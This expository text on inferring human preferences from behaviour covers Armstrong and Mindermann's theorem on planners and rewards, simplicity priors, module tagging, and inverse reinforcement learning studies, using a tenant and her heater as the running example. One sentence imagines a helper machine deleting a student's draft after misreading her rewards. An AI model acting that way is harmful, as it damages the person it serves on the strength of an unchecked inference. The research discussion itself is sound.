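Suppose that Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and the shortest program for π applies ṗ to Ṙ. The intended pair is then about as simple as the policy, but so are the degenerate pairs. The inequality behind the theorem, K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some constant c, shows only that these pairs are about equally simple. The intended pair is the simplest only if the extra code in the degenerate pairs makes them longer.

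Kokotajlo thought that the right pair would be the simplest. He argued that a theory with a pointless twist added is slightly longer than the theory itself, and that Occam's razor relies on this in every field. One participant objected that if N pairs have similar complexity, the right one has only about a one in N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that the order is not random, because the rivals are modified versions of the right pair.

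The reply works for rivals that add something to the intended pair, such as an instruction to ignore the reward function. It is less convincing for the sign-reversed pair, (−ṗ, −Ṙ), because reversing the signs need not make the program longer. A programmer can make the planner look for the lowest total instead of the highest by replacing "max" with "min", and can reverse the reward function by swapping its points and penalties.

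In a hypothetical case that favours Kokotajlo, the intended pair takes a million bits, reversing the signs adds two bits, and the indifferent pair's extra code adds ten. The odds formula, 2^d to 1, favours the intended pair by 4 to 1 over the sign-reversed pair and by 1,024 to 1 over the indifferent pair. If these were the only candidates, their probabilities would be as follows:

| Pair (hypothetical figures) | Length in bits | Probability |
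|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1,000,000 | 79.9% |
| Sign-reversed | 1,000,002 | 20.0% |
| Indifferent | 1,000,010 | 0.1% |

The observer would choose the right pair but still assign a one in five chance that the tenant dislikes everything she seems to like. If instead the intended pair needed 100 more bits for judgements about bias, the indifferent pair would be 90 bits shorter, and the observer would favour it by odds of about 10^27 to 1.

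Kokotajlo objected that if simplicity could not separate a planner-reward pair from its negative, it could not separate any theory from a version with two reversals that cancel. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor does work in other fields, so the difficulty must be special to this one. The difference lies in how people use the parts. If physicists swapped the labels for positive and negative charge, all their predictions would stay the same. The tenant's controller uses the reward function without her planner, so the reversals no longer cancel, and the sign of the reward determines whether the heater stays on.

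Kokotajlo also gave an everyday example in which favouring the simpler explanation seems to identify the right motive. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. One explanation is that the person does care and has a separate excuse for each failure, and a simpler one is that they want to seem caring, to others and to themselves. Many people would accept the simpler explanation. But both explanations assume that the person acts roughly sensibly on whatever motive they have. The observer has therefore already restricted the planner, and is using simplicity to choose between reward functions for it.

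### What the language contributes

The choice of language affects each side differently. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the shortest program, the intended pair's lead depends on how much extra code its rivals need. In a language where they need one extra bit, the odds would be only 2 to 1. His hypothesis may also be true in some languages and false in others, because a different set of basic operations may make another program for π the shortest.

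Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture requires the intended pair's complexity to exceed the minimum by clearly more than the theorem's constant c. They give no figure for c, which depends on the language used to measure complexity. A conjecture that rests on a few dozen judgements about bias might therefore hold in one language and fail in another.

Armstrong thought that people misjudge how complex the intended pair is because they already have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others. Dividing behaviour into preferences and mistakes is simple only with that ability, and since people can't switch it off, the division always feels simple to them. Programmers could give the intended pair a short description by building a human theory of mind into a programming language. But the same description could also serve to write π in the degenerate pairs, so they would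 still be at most a little longer than the intended pair. The programmers would also have supplied the judgements that the simplicity prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ruling out bad pairs by hand runs into a similar difficulty. Armstrong estimated that two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but other pairs almost as degenerate would take their place. Anyone who excluded those too would essentially have defined the intended pair themselves.

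### A policy without a planner

Kokotajlo did not believe his own hypothesis. He suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, but he disputed the arguments for that conclusion. One of his reasons for the suspicion was that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have nothing to do with the person. A universe with simple laws might contain beings who simulate ours and write the person's policy somewhere conspicuous. A program that ran their universe until the writing appeared and then read it out could be very short, but it would be extremely slow. He therefore thought that a prior that penalises running time might suit a finite mind better. Armstrong pointed out that the degenerate pairs survive such penalties too, and Kokotajlo answered that the intended pair might still be the best by that measure.

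His other reason was that the simplest generator of human behaviour probably doesn't divide into a planner and a reward function. He expected better theories of the brain to describe many components. People would then have to argue about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and they could call the first group the reward and the second the planner. Another participant said more bluntly that it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did.

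Armstrong agreed that the division is not a natural fact about the world. He called it a case of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because it is useful to do so. If he is right, π* does not contain the intended pair, and K(ṗ, Ṙ | π*) includes the bits needed to sort the actual parts of π* into two roles that they may not fit. That supports Conjecture 9 more directly than the amount of detail in human biases does, although the number of bits could still be small if a short rule did the sorting.

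The tenant's brain might contain one circuit that responds to cold, another that keeps her in bed when she is tired, and a habit of turning the switch when she gets up. A shorter description of the second circuit would not settle whether it expresses a wish to rest or gets in the way of her wish for a cold bedroom.

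## The desired graph, 2020

An observer who could trace every circuit in the tenant's brain would know much more about her than her policy, but might still not know what she wants. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) explains what the theorem on simplicity means in practice. In response, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He expected that it would not, unless the observer also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that a post on this issue was coming.

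In that second post, also called *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong claims that simplicity is very effective on its own for inferring an agent's algorithm from its behaviour. But he says it fails for inferring correctly tagged modules from the algorithm, even if the observer knows in advance how the tagged modules should connect. He has a good argument for the second claim, but the first is too strong.

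### Fitting an algorithm into a graph

At his collaborator Rebecca Gorman's suggestion, Armstrong borrowed from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from their inputs and outputs. In his scheme, complete access at one of the three levels (black-box, white-box and structured white-box) gives complete knowledge at that level, so the hard cases arise when the observer wants knowledge of a higher level. People have mixed access to one another. They see behaviour from outside, but their theory of mind also supplies some of the tags, such as "fear" for someone who freezes on a stage.

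Without any rules, an observer can put any tag on any module. For example, one module in Armstrong's diagrams is tagged "Tuna". A very weak rule is that the arrows between modules must match those in a diagram Armstrong calls the desired graph. In his example, knowledge feeds "beliefs" and "preferences", and both feed an "action selector". The observer erases the tags from the agent's algorithm and then looks for ways to put them back that reproduce this graph.

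Armstrong includes an arrow from knowledge to preferences because human preferences vary with circumstances, although an ideal agent's preferences would not change with what it learns. He also sees no clear line between preferences that depend on observations and those that don't. Someone who eats when hungry may have a preference for eating that arises only with hunger, or a constant preference for eating when hungry. Finally, he didn't want the whole method to fail because of one stray neuron, or because two modules share some memory. But this arrow puts beliefs and preferences in identical positions in the graph.

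### Swapping the tags

The untagged modules can be numbered 1 to 4 so that module 1 feeds modules 2 and 3, which both feed module 4. Only module 1 can be knowledge, and only module 4 can be the action selector. The other two tags can be placed in two ways. Tagging t₁ puts "beliefs" on module 2 and "preferences" on module 3, and t₂ swaps them.

No score that depends only on the untagged graph G can favour one of these taggings. Let σ be the renumbering that exchanges 2 and 3. Since the numbers are arbitrary, a score S must stay the same when someone renumbers the modules and moves the tags along with them:

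S(G, t₁) = S(σG, σt₁)

But σG is the same graph as G, because modules 2 and 3 have the same arrows in and out, and σt₁ is t₂. Therefore

S(G, t₁) = S(G, t₂)

The result has nothing to do with simplicity in particular. It holds for any score that ignores what is inside the modules.

Real modules do differ inside, so a score that takes their code into account could break the tie. Description length barely does. Any program that prints the algorithm A with one tagging will print it with the other if someone adds an instruction to exchange two words, so for some small constant c,

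|K(A, t₁) − K(A, t₂)| ≤ c

A different rule might label whichever module has more code "beliefs". That would usually give a definite answer, but the observer would need a reason to think that beliefs take more code than preferences, and that reason would be an assumption about beliefs.

Suppose modules 2 and 3 in the tenant's brain each hold a temperature, and she turns the heater on whenever the one in module 2 is lower. Tonight module 2 holds 12 degrees and module 3 holds 18. Under t₁, she expects the bedroom to fall to 12 degrees and wants it at 18, so she turns the heater on. Under t₂, she expects 18 degrees and wants 12, but turns the heater on anyway. The landlord's controller should leave the heater running in the first case and switch it off in the second.

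Most people would dismiss t₂ because, like the sign-reversed pair, it has the tenant working against her own wishes. They would be assuming that she acts roughly sensibly, but the graph contains no such premise about her planning.

### Moving the boundaries

If the modules are fixed, one bit of outside information is enough to choose between t₁ and t₂. But the desired graph doesn't limit the size of the modules, and an observer with the complete code can divide that code into different modules. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong redrew his example so that one module took up most of the agent and "preferences" took up very little. He added that even the boundary between agent and world is unclear, since drivers often say that they feel the wheels of the car.

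In the case that worries Armstrong most, "beliefs" and "preferences" each just pass on information from the knowledge module unchanged, and the action selector does everything else. This division still fits the desired graph because all the arrows are in the right places. He argues that it is also simpler than a reasonable division, because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins.

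The reasoning behind the theorem on degenerate pairs applies here too. Take any tagging t that fits the graph. A description of the algorithm together with its tags already contains a description of the algorithm, and adding two conduits to the algorithm takes a fixed number of bits. So for some constant c,

K(A, conduits) ≤ K(A, t) + c

The conduit version is therefore never much longer than the right one, but the right one can be longer by the number of bits needed to describe its boundaries. Suppose a program has a thousand lines, with the beliefs, preferences and action selector each in one continuous block, in that order. There are about half a million ways to place the two boundaries, so specifying them takes 19 bits. If the modules are scattered through the code, sorting the lines into three groups can take almost 1,600 bits.

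These figures are not Armstrong's, but they suggest that his claim is more likely to hold for large agents than for small ones. A ten-line program has only 36 ways to place the two boundaries, so specifying a placement takes about five bits, and the conduits could easily need more code than that. After Armstrong's talk, Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether it matters if an agent searches through options or designs them. Armstrong answered that a program for unrestricted search is so short that there are few ways to interpret it, which is why toy examples are too simple to be of much use.

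Armstrong describes the conduit case as almost exactly the indifferent planner from his NeurIPS paper with Mindermann. The other two degenerate pairs are the reverse, with "preferences" making up nearly all of the agent and the action selector only a small part.

| Division of the agent | What "preferences" does | What the action selector does | Matching degenerate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduits | Passes information on | Works out the whole policy | Indifferent planner, zero reward |
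| Preferences take over | Works out the policy and gives its action the highest value | Picks the highest value | Greedy planner, R_π |
| Preferences take over, signs reversed | Works out the policy and gives its action the lowest value | Picks the lowest value | Anti-greedy planner, −R_π |

The first match is only approximate because a reward of zero contains no information, whereas the conduits carry all the information the action selector needs. The difference hardly matters for the landlord's controller, because a module that only relays information about tonight's weather provides none about how warm the tenant wants to be.

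### How far simplicity gets from behaviour to mechanism

Armstrong contrasts these failures with the step from black box to white box, but he offers little evidence that simplicity works well there. Some of his examples of different mechanisms with the same behaviour contain useless additions, such as epicycles that do nothing, or angels who push particles along the paths that general relativity predicts. A preference for short descriptions gets rid of those. Another example is quantum mechanics, which physicists first formulated in two very different ways, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, before showing that the two were equivalent. It is much less obvious which of these is simpler, or what it would mean for the simpler one to be the real mechanism.

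Engineers who identify systems from data don't usually rely on simplicity alone either. Armstrong describes them as choosing whichever model suits the purpose, so linear regression is good enough for many rough jobs but would be a stupid choice for calibrating a sensitive particle detector. In the "grey-box" approach, they select a class of models in advance and use the data to choose within it. That selection is a modelling assumption, and it explains some of the success that Armstrong credits to simplicity.

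The earlier results support the narrower claim that simplicity selects the smallest table of states that fits the complete behaviour of a deterministic finite-state machine. This is less than white-box knowledge, because the table does not specify the wiring of the six-tick box. Even when an observer can measure the parts, the graph with the fewest arrows can be wrong, as it is for the heater.

Inferring mechanism from behaviour still differs from inferring tags from mechanism. Someone who doubts the wiring of the six-tick box can test it by jamming a counter. In Armstrong's argument, the observer already has the whole algorithm, and so could predict the result of jamming any module, but would not know from this what anyone means by "preferences".

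### Reusable modules

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that simplicity would favour sensible boundaries. A program built from reusable parts is shorter than an equivalent one with the same code pasted in many places, and the boundaries add little length by comparison. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from the rest of the agent.

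The commenter replied with an example from hockey, where the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. A description that separates what each team wants from how it plays only needs to change which net each team attacks, whereas a description that mixes the two would have to revise every move. The commenter also argued that the idea of preferences helps people predict how others will change their plans when they learn something new, so an AI will probably find it useful too.

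This is a good argument that some boundaries are worth the bits they add, but a short modular program doesn't have to use its own modules as the tagged ones. The conduit version can include the same efficient program, with its reusable parts, inside its action selector. Modularity does shorten the description of the right tagging. If the program already has fifty named parts, specifying which one is "beliefs" and which is "preferences" takes about eleven bits, however long the parts are. That brings the two versions closer in simplicity but doesn't make the right one clearly simpler.

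The hockey example also doesn't determine the tags. The part that changes when the teams switch ends might be a preference, if the players want the puck in the left-hand net in the first period and the right-hand net in the second. It might equally be a belief, if they always want the puck in their opponents' net and have to remember which one that is. In both accounts, the same part is isolated and changes at the same moment.

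Armstrong again replied that such divisions may be simple only for those with a human theory of mind. But he conceded that they might be simple for other agents too, and said the question was worth investigating empirically.

### Preferences that only onlookers compute

Another commenter doubted that there was anything in the agent to tag. An algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be the output of some function of them:

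preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

The agent itself might never compute f. In that case, f would exist only in the minds of observers, and a programmer building the agent would have no use for it. One reply was that f would then be a tagged model at another level, in the observers' minds. Another was that every model is in some observer's mind, including a model of where the agent's boundaries are, so preferences raise no special problem.

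Armstrong largely agreed with the objection, as he had in the dispute with Kokotajlo. The programmer could label the variables, but someone else's labels might be clearer or more useful for a different purpose. He thought preferences might still prove to be a "natural" abstraction, once people had put some effort into defining what they naturally are.

If the commenter is right, the desired graph is the wrong tool, because the observer is looking for a module that does not exist. A simplicity prior over f would not help much, because the shortest function gives the same answer whatever the parameters are, which is another form of the indifferent pair's zero reward. A function that reports what the tenant would want if she were never tired could be correct and useful, but it would be longer, and it would depend on someone's view that tiredness interferes with her wishes instead of being one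 of them.

After Armstrong's talk, the AI researcher Daniel Filan suggested that "preferences" should mean something narrower than whatever in a person's head affects their decisions. To prefer something is, among other things, to be more inclined to choose it. Armstrong accepted this, and said he had deliberately used very loose assumptions to show that the graph excludes huge numbers of possibilities but still leaves an observer with far too many. He proposes adding assumptions about what the tags mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

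### Two scenarios

Armstrong did not claim to know how many assumptions an observer would need. The first of his two posts describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, both of which start from a consequence of the theorem. A simple procedure that extracted variables belonging only to preferences, or only to biases, from a person's policy would separate the two, which the theorem rules out. Any variable that an observer can easily extract will therefore tend to be a mixture. For example, principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that looks for the few dimensions along which data vary most, would find dimensions that combine beliefs, preferences and biases.

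In the optimistic scenario, a small set of labelled examples, D, is enough to distinguish them. D might include the statements that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often fail to think of actions they have never seen. From these the algorithm forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which turn out to be close to the human ones. It can then use a much larger body of material, D′, including psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels.

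Without D, the extra material would not help. One of the simplest explanations of a person's policy together with D′ is that the person is always rational and that everything in D′ is a speech act, said for its effect and not because it is true. People already read a dishonest politician's speeches this way. According to Armstrong, adding the policies of every other human being would not change this. In his talk he hoped that perhaps the first 2 per cent of the work would be the hardest and the remaining 98 per cent easy.

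In the pessimistic scenario, the human categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong had argued elsewhere that anchoring is formally very close to a taste preference, and he thinks it has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, as when the moral preference for purity draws on some of the mechanisms of disgust. An algorithm might then learn categories that fit the labelled examples but fail badly on other cases. From a psychology paper, such an algorithm would learn only that a human had written the paper, which it could have predicted.

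More intelligence would not solve this problem, because understanding the material requires the categories that the material is supposed to teach. Armstrong gives the example of a website that quotes Herodotus as saying that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would check whether the quotation is genuine and ask what Herodotus had lived through, relying throughout on an existing sense of what people value and how they exaggerate. Armstrong points out that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power will fail to classify images if the labels are wrong or if it has too few examples to settle the ambiguous cases.

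People can interpret one another, at least roughly, so an algorithm might look for the part of the brain that does this and copy it. Armstrong calls this part the "Human Agency Interpreter". If a few examples are enough to isolate it, the algorithm can use it to sort everything else. But it may be as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are, in which case the algorithm would need a theory of mind before it could find the one in the brain.

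Sammy Martin, another commenter, suggested a way to manage with fewer labels. People sometimes approve of things that they don't do. If the tenant leaves the heater on every night but approves when someone else switches it off, an observer could compare the two responses. Martin's idea was that her beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, so any difference between the responses must come from bias. Armstrong called the insights useful. The method would support the view that she is too tired to get up, provided that her preferences are the same. If she approves only because her landlord pays for the heating and she wants to seem considerate, the difference comes from a second preference, and the observer would mistake it for a bias.

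## Assumptions that supply what simplicity lacks, 2016–2024

Martin's method works only if the tenant's preferences stay the same when someone else turns the switch, and her behaviour cannot show whether they do. In their NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise like this a normative assumption, a claim about an agent's values or biases that nobody can deduce from observation alone. People evidently rely on such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong, even though the theorem on planners and rewards applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

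Researchers have proposed several assumptions that a machine could use instead of simplicity. They differ in which absurd accounts of the agent they rule out and in how badly they mislead an observer when they are false.

### Assuming that the agent plans well

The oldest proposal is to assume that the agent is fully rational. This rules out the planner that ignores its reward function and the planner that minimises it, but still allows a reward function that is always zero and R_π, which rewards the tenant for doing exactly what she does.

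A common alternative is noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality, in which the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect in the long run after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If the reward were zero, every action would have the same Q and the agent would choose at random, so an agent that regularly favours some actions over others must have a non-zero reward.

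R_π survives in a softer form. Cao and colleagues worked out every reward function that fits the policy of an agent of a closely related kind, which receives a bonus of weight λ for keeping its choices random. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. Setting them all to zero leaves R = λ log π, which rewards each action according to how often the agent takes it.

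Suppose the tenant decides every hour whether to run the heater, and the room is warm an hour later if she does and cold if she doesn't. She runs it 90 per cent of the time, whatever the current temperature. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, she may care only about the heater's glow, and value it at 2.2 points an hour. Or she may care only about warmth, and value an hour in a warm room 2.4 points more than an hour in a cold one. The warmth comes an hour after she decides, so discounting reduces the 2.4 points to 2.2.

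This ambiguity is harmless as long as her circumstances stay the same, because the two explanations rank all her policies in the same order. The ambiguity matters if the landlord wants to replace the heater with pipes under the floor, which don't glow. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted, and here such a method would choose the glow as the explanation.

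Evidence from different circumstances can separate the two. These are the predicted chances that she runs the heater:

| Circumstances | She likes the glow | She likes the warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 90% | 77% |
| Last hour before she moves out | 90% | 50% |

Cao and colleagues proved that two policies for the same reward usually determine it, up to an added constant, if the discount rates or the effects of actions differ in a suitable way. A known end date can also make this possible if the reward doesn't change over time. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts in different environments.

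Not every difference helps. In the tenant's original routine, evening follows morning whatever she does, so the future never affects her choices and a different discount rate would reveal nothing. Nearly equal discount rates reveal almost nothing. If the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89, a tenant who likes warmth runs the heater 89.8 per cent of the time instead of 90, and it would take tens of thousands of observations to detect the difference.

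The method also requires the reward function to be the same in both cases. If the observer lets the reward depend on the circumstances, a separate R_π for each will fit again. The observer must also know how the agent discounts future rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier papers it reviews on identifiability all assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. People often discount differently. Many would choose in advance to receive $110 on day 31 rather than $100 on day 30, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

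An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is rational will mistake its errors for preferences. Allowing for random errors explains occasional mistakes but not regular ones. If the tenant had a one in ten chance each evening of leaving the heater on by mistake, the chance of her doing so on sixty evenings in a row would be 10^−60, so the observer would conclude that she likes warm nights, even if she is just too tired to get up and turn it off.

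*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An observer who assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

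### Assuming that preferences change slowly

Armstrong's suggestion for the desired graph, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, says nothing about how well the agent plans. He doesn't give a formula, but he has in mind the amount of information that observations add to each module. One way to measure this is to count the bits that tonight's observation O adds to a module M, for someone who already knows the module's state last night:

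I(Oₜ; Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁)

In the tenant's brain, module 2 holds 12 degrees tonight and module 3 holds 18. If the weather report sets module 2 to one of eight values each night, all equally likely whatever the previous night's value, observation adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits a night to that module. Module 3 switches to one of the other seven values about once in a hundred nights, which comes to at most 0.11 bits a night. If preferences change more slowly than beliefs, module 3 must hold her preferences and module 2 her beliefs, so she expects 12 degrees and wants 18.

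This breaks the tie between the two taggings because the score now depends on what happens inside the modules, and the assumption gives a way to interpret the difference. It also excludes the division in which "beliefs" and "preferences" are both conduits for the same information, since both would change by 3 bits a night. But a conduit that relays only the current year would be wrongly classified as a very stable preference.

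This assumption does not rule out the other false solutions. A reward of zero never changes, and R_π, considered as a function, does not change as long as the policy stays the same. The negative of a reward function changes exactly as fast as the original, so we cannot use slowness to tell whether the tenant likes or dislikes warm nights.

The assumption is also false for many individual beliefs and preferences. The tenant's belief that her landlord pays for the heating may last for years, while her appetite changes several times a day. If she lived somewhere where every night was the same and had a fever that kept changing the temperature she wanted, the rule would put both tags on the wrong modules. The assumption is more plausible as a statement about most of a person's preferences than as a test for any one of them.

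### Reading the agent's program

An observer who can inspect the algorithm may not need to rely on such general tendencies. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs he could hold, but he has been betting very confidently. If Alice calls, the hand ends and the winner takes the money.

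She calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Two possible programs for Alice make the same decision:

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the chance is | Above one half | Below one half |
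| Estimate in this hand | High | Low |
| Decision | Call | Call |

Reading the program can reveal what Alice wants only if its variable names are accurate. If the variable named for her chance of winning actually holds her chance of losing, the money program describes someone who calls when she expects to lose. An observer could test the name by computing the variable for thousands of hands and checking whether it rises when Alice is more likely to win. Treating a variable that tracks the chance of winning as a *belief* about winning is a further assumption, though a very natural one.

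Watching Alice play other hands would also help in practice, particularly hands in which she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who draw conclusions from such hands already make many normative assumptions, such as that Alice doesn't reliably act against her own wishes.

Armstrong has also described a short rule, which he calls α, for extracting a reward function from source code. It searches the agent's program for two objects. One takes a history of actions and observations and returns a number. The other takes the first object and a history and returns an action. If α can also establish that the agent chooses its actions by running the second on the first, it returns the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns zero.

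Such a rule can be much simpler than what it finds, just as "copy out chapter three" is a short instruction however long the chapter is. If C is the agent's code and R the reward function that α extracts from it, then for a small constant c,

K(R | C) ≤ K(α) + c

A rule α that is a few thousand bits long could therefore extract a reward function that is a million bits long. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture about the intended pair, because the conjecture concerns someone who has the shortest program for the policy, while α requires the program that the agent actually runs.

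The rule also needs that program to be readable. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program computes for every possible program. A programmer can easily hide a reward function by spreading it through the planner's code, or by replacing both the planner and the reward function with a huge table of actions. The rule then returns zero, as it would for a human brain, but this failure is easy to notice.

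Another problem is that α checks only each object's inputs and outputs. Suppose a heating program calculates the tenant's discomfort and chooses the action that minimises it. Discomfort is a number that depends on the history, so α would return it as the reward, and a controller that maximised it would make the room as unpleasant as possible. α could also accept a temperature forecast as the reward if the program passes it to the part that chooses actions. Requiring the second object to search for the highest value would exclude both, but this is the assumption of rationality again, applied to code instead of behaviour. Even with this check, α would accept R_π if somebody had written the agent to maximise it.

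For people, Armstrong wants a more complicated version that only has to work on human brains and can contain any number of assumptions about them, but nobody has written one. He sees no reason in principle why such a version would have to be as complex as the preferences it extracts.

### Judgements supplied by people

Assumptions can also come from what people already think about one another. Armstrong's examples include the beliefs that a certain situation changes someone's preferences, that a certain behaviour shows a bias, that sudden changes in preference accompany personal crises, and that a red face and shouting mean anger. With enough of these, "preference" becomes what philosophers call a thick concept, one with so many assumptions attached that only something that is clearly a preference would fit.

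Labelling the tenant's behaviour on tired evenings as a mistake rules out every account in which she enjoys the warmth then, but leaves accounts that match on those evenings and differ on everything else. If the label is wrong, the true account is among those ruled out. A neighbour who thinks that anyone who heats a bedroom at night must be lazy would label her taste as a bias, and observing her more would not correct this.

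One commenter who thought Armstrong too pessimistic suggested a simple way to score pairs of planner and reward function, using examples of things people do, such as making a sandwich, and things they don't, such as stabbing themselves. A pair would score better if it predicted the behaviour, if its reward function was higher for things people do than for things they don't, and if both parts were simple, especially the reward function. Armstrong doubted that such constraints would be enough and expected them to look trickier once someone spelled them out.

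The proposal excludes a zero reward and reversed signs, and its penalty on complicated rewards counts against R_π. But it assumes that people mostly get what they want. A simple reward for warm nights would score well for the tired tenant, because she leaves her heater on every evening even though she would rather sleep in the cold.

### Learning the planner from examples

In 2019, Shah and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of whether a machine could learn biases from data with only light assumptions. They simulated agents moving around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent planned perfectly. Two overvalued nearby rewards and, like Evans's simulated diners, one gave in to temptation while the other foresaw it. A fourth looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work and the other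 underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

In place of a fixed planner, the researchers used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and train the network to match the agent's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps. This doesn't exclude reversed signs, so they added one of two further assumptions:

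- The observer knows what the agent wants in some cases. The network learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
- The agent is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate 7,000 policies of a simulated perfect planner, and then the researchers trained it together with the unknown rewards on 8,000 policies of the actual agent.

They measured success by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and calculating how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned. The averages over all twelve agents were as follows:

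| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the results depended on assuming that the agent was close to optimal. Without that assumption, the system inferred nearly useless rewards but was the best at predicting what agents would do. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads one to expect that a system can predict behaviour well while inferring the wrong rewards, and here an ordinary neural network did so, rather than a planner invented for a proof.

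The gains from learning were smaller than they appear in the table, because all five methods used a network that planned only approximately. For the perfect planner, the two successful learning methods earned 86.9 and 88.5 per cent, while an exact planning calculation earned 98.1. The exact calculation assumed that every agent was optimal, yet it also did better than both learning methods for each of the five agents with a bias and no noise. It failed when agents were noisy, earning 8.7 per cent for the noisy version of the perfect planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what people already know about human biases.

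The experiment was also easier than the real problem in some respects. The researchers knew the simulated agents' true rewards because they had written them, but for a person, someone has to judge what the "known" rewards are. The researchers also assumed that rewards depend only on where the agent is, not on what it does, which excludes R_π in its usual form.

Biases can help an observer infer what a person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can therefore learn more from the optimist, but only if they already know about the optimism.

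### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the planner produces a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the question as follows. The agent's true reward function is R*, and its true planner g produces the policy g(R*). The observer assumes a different planner, f, and so arrives at some reward function R_h for which

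f(R_h) = g(R*)

The error is harmless if R_h and R* always rank policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens exactly when the two functions differ by some combination of three changes. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The third changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Once averaged over outcomes, the rewards for the heater's glow and for its warmth differ by the second change.

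Suppose the assumed planner never confuses reward functions that rank policies differently. It then tolerates exactly those errors that are equivalent to feeding it a harmlessly altered reward function:

g(R) = f(t(R)), where t makes only harmless changes

Assuming the wrong β for a noisily rational agent is an error of this kind. If the tenant's true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, but in the same order. Rescaling the rewards corrects this error, but it can't correct most other ways of misunderstanding a person.

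The 2022 framework classifies an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it treats a slight error and a total reversal alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error. Ordinary numerical distance would be misleading, because R and 100R are far apart but rank all policies the same way, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. The paper's measure first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then scales what is left to a standard length. It runs from 0, when the rankings are the same, to 1.

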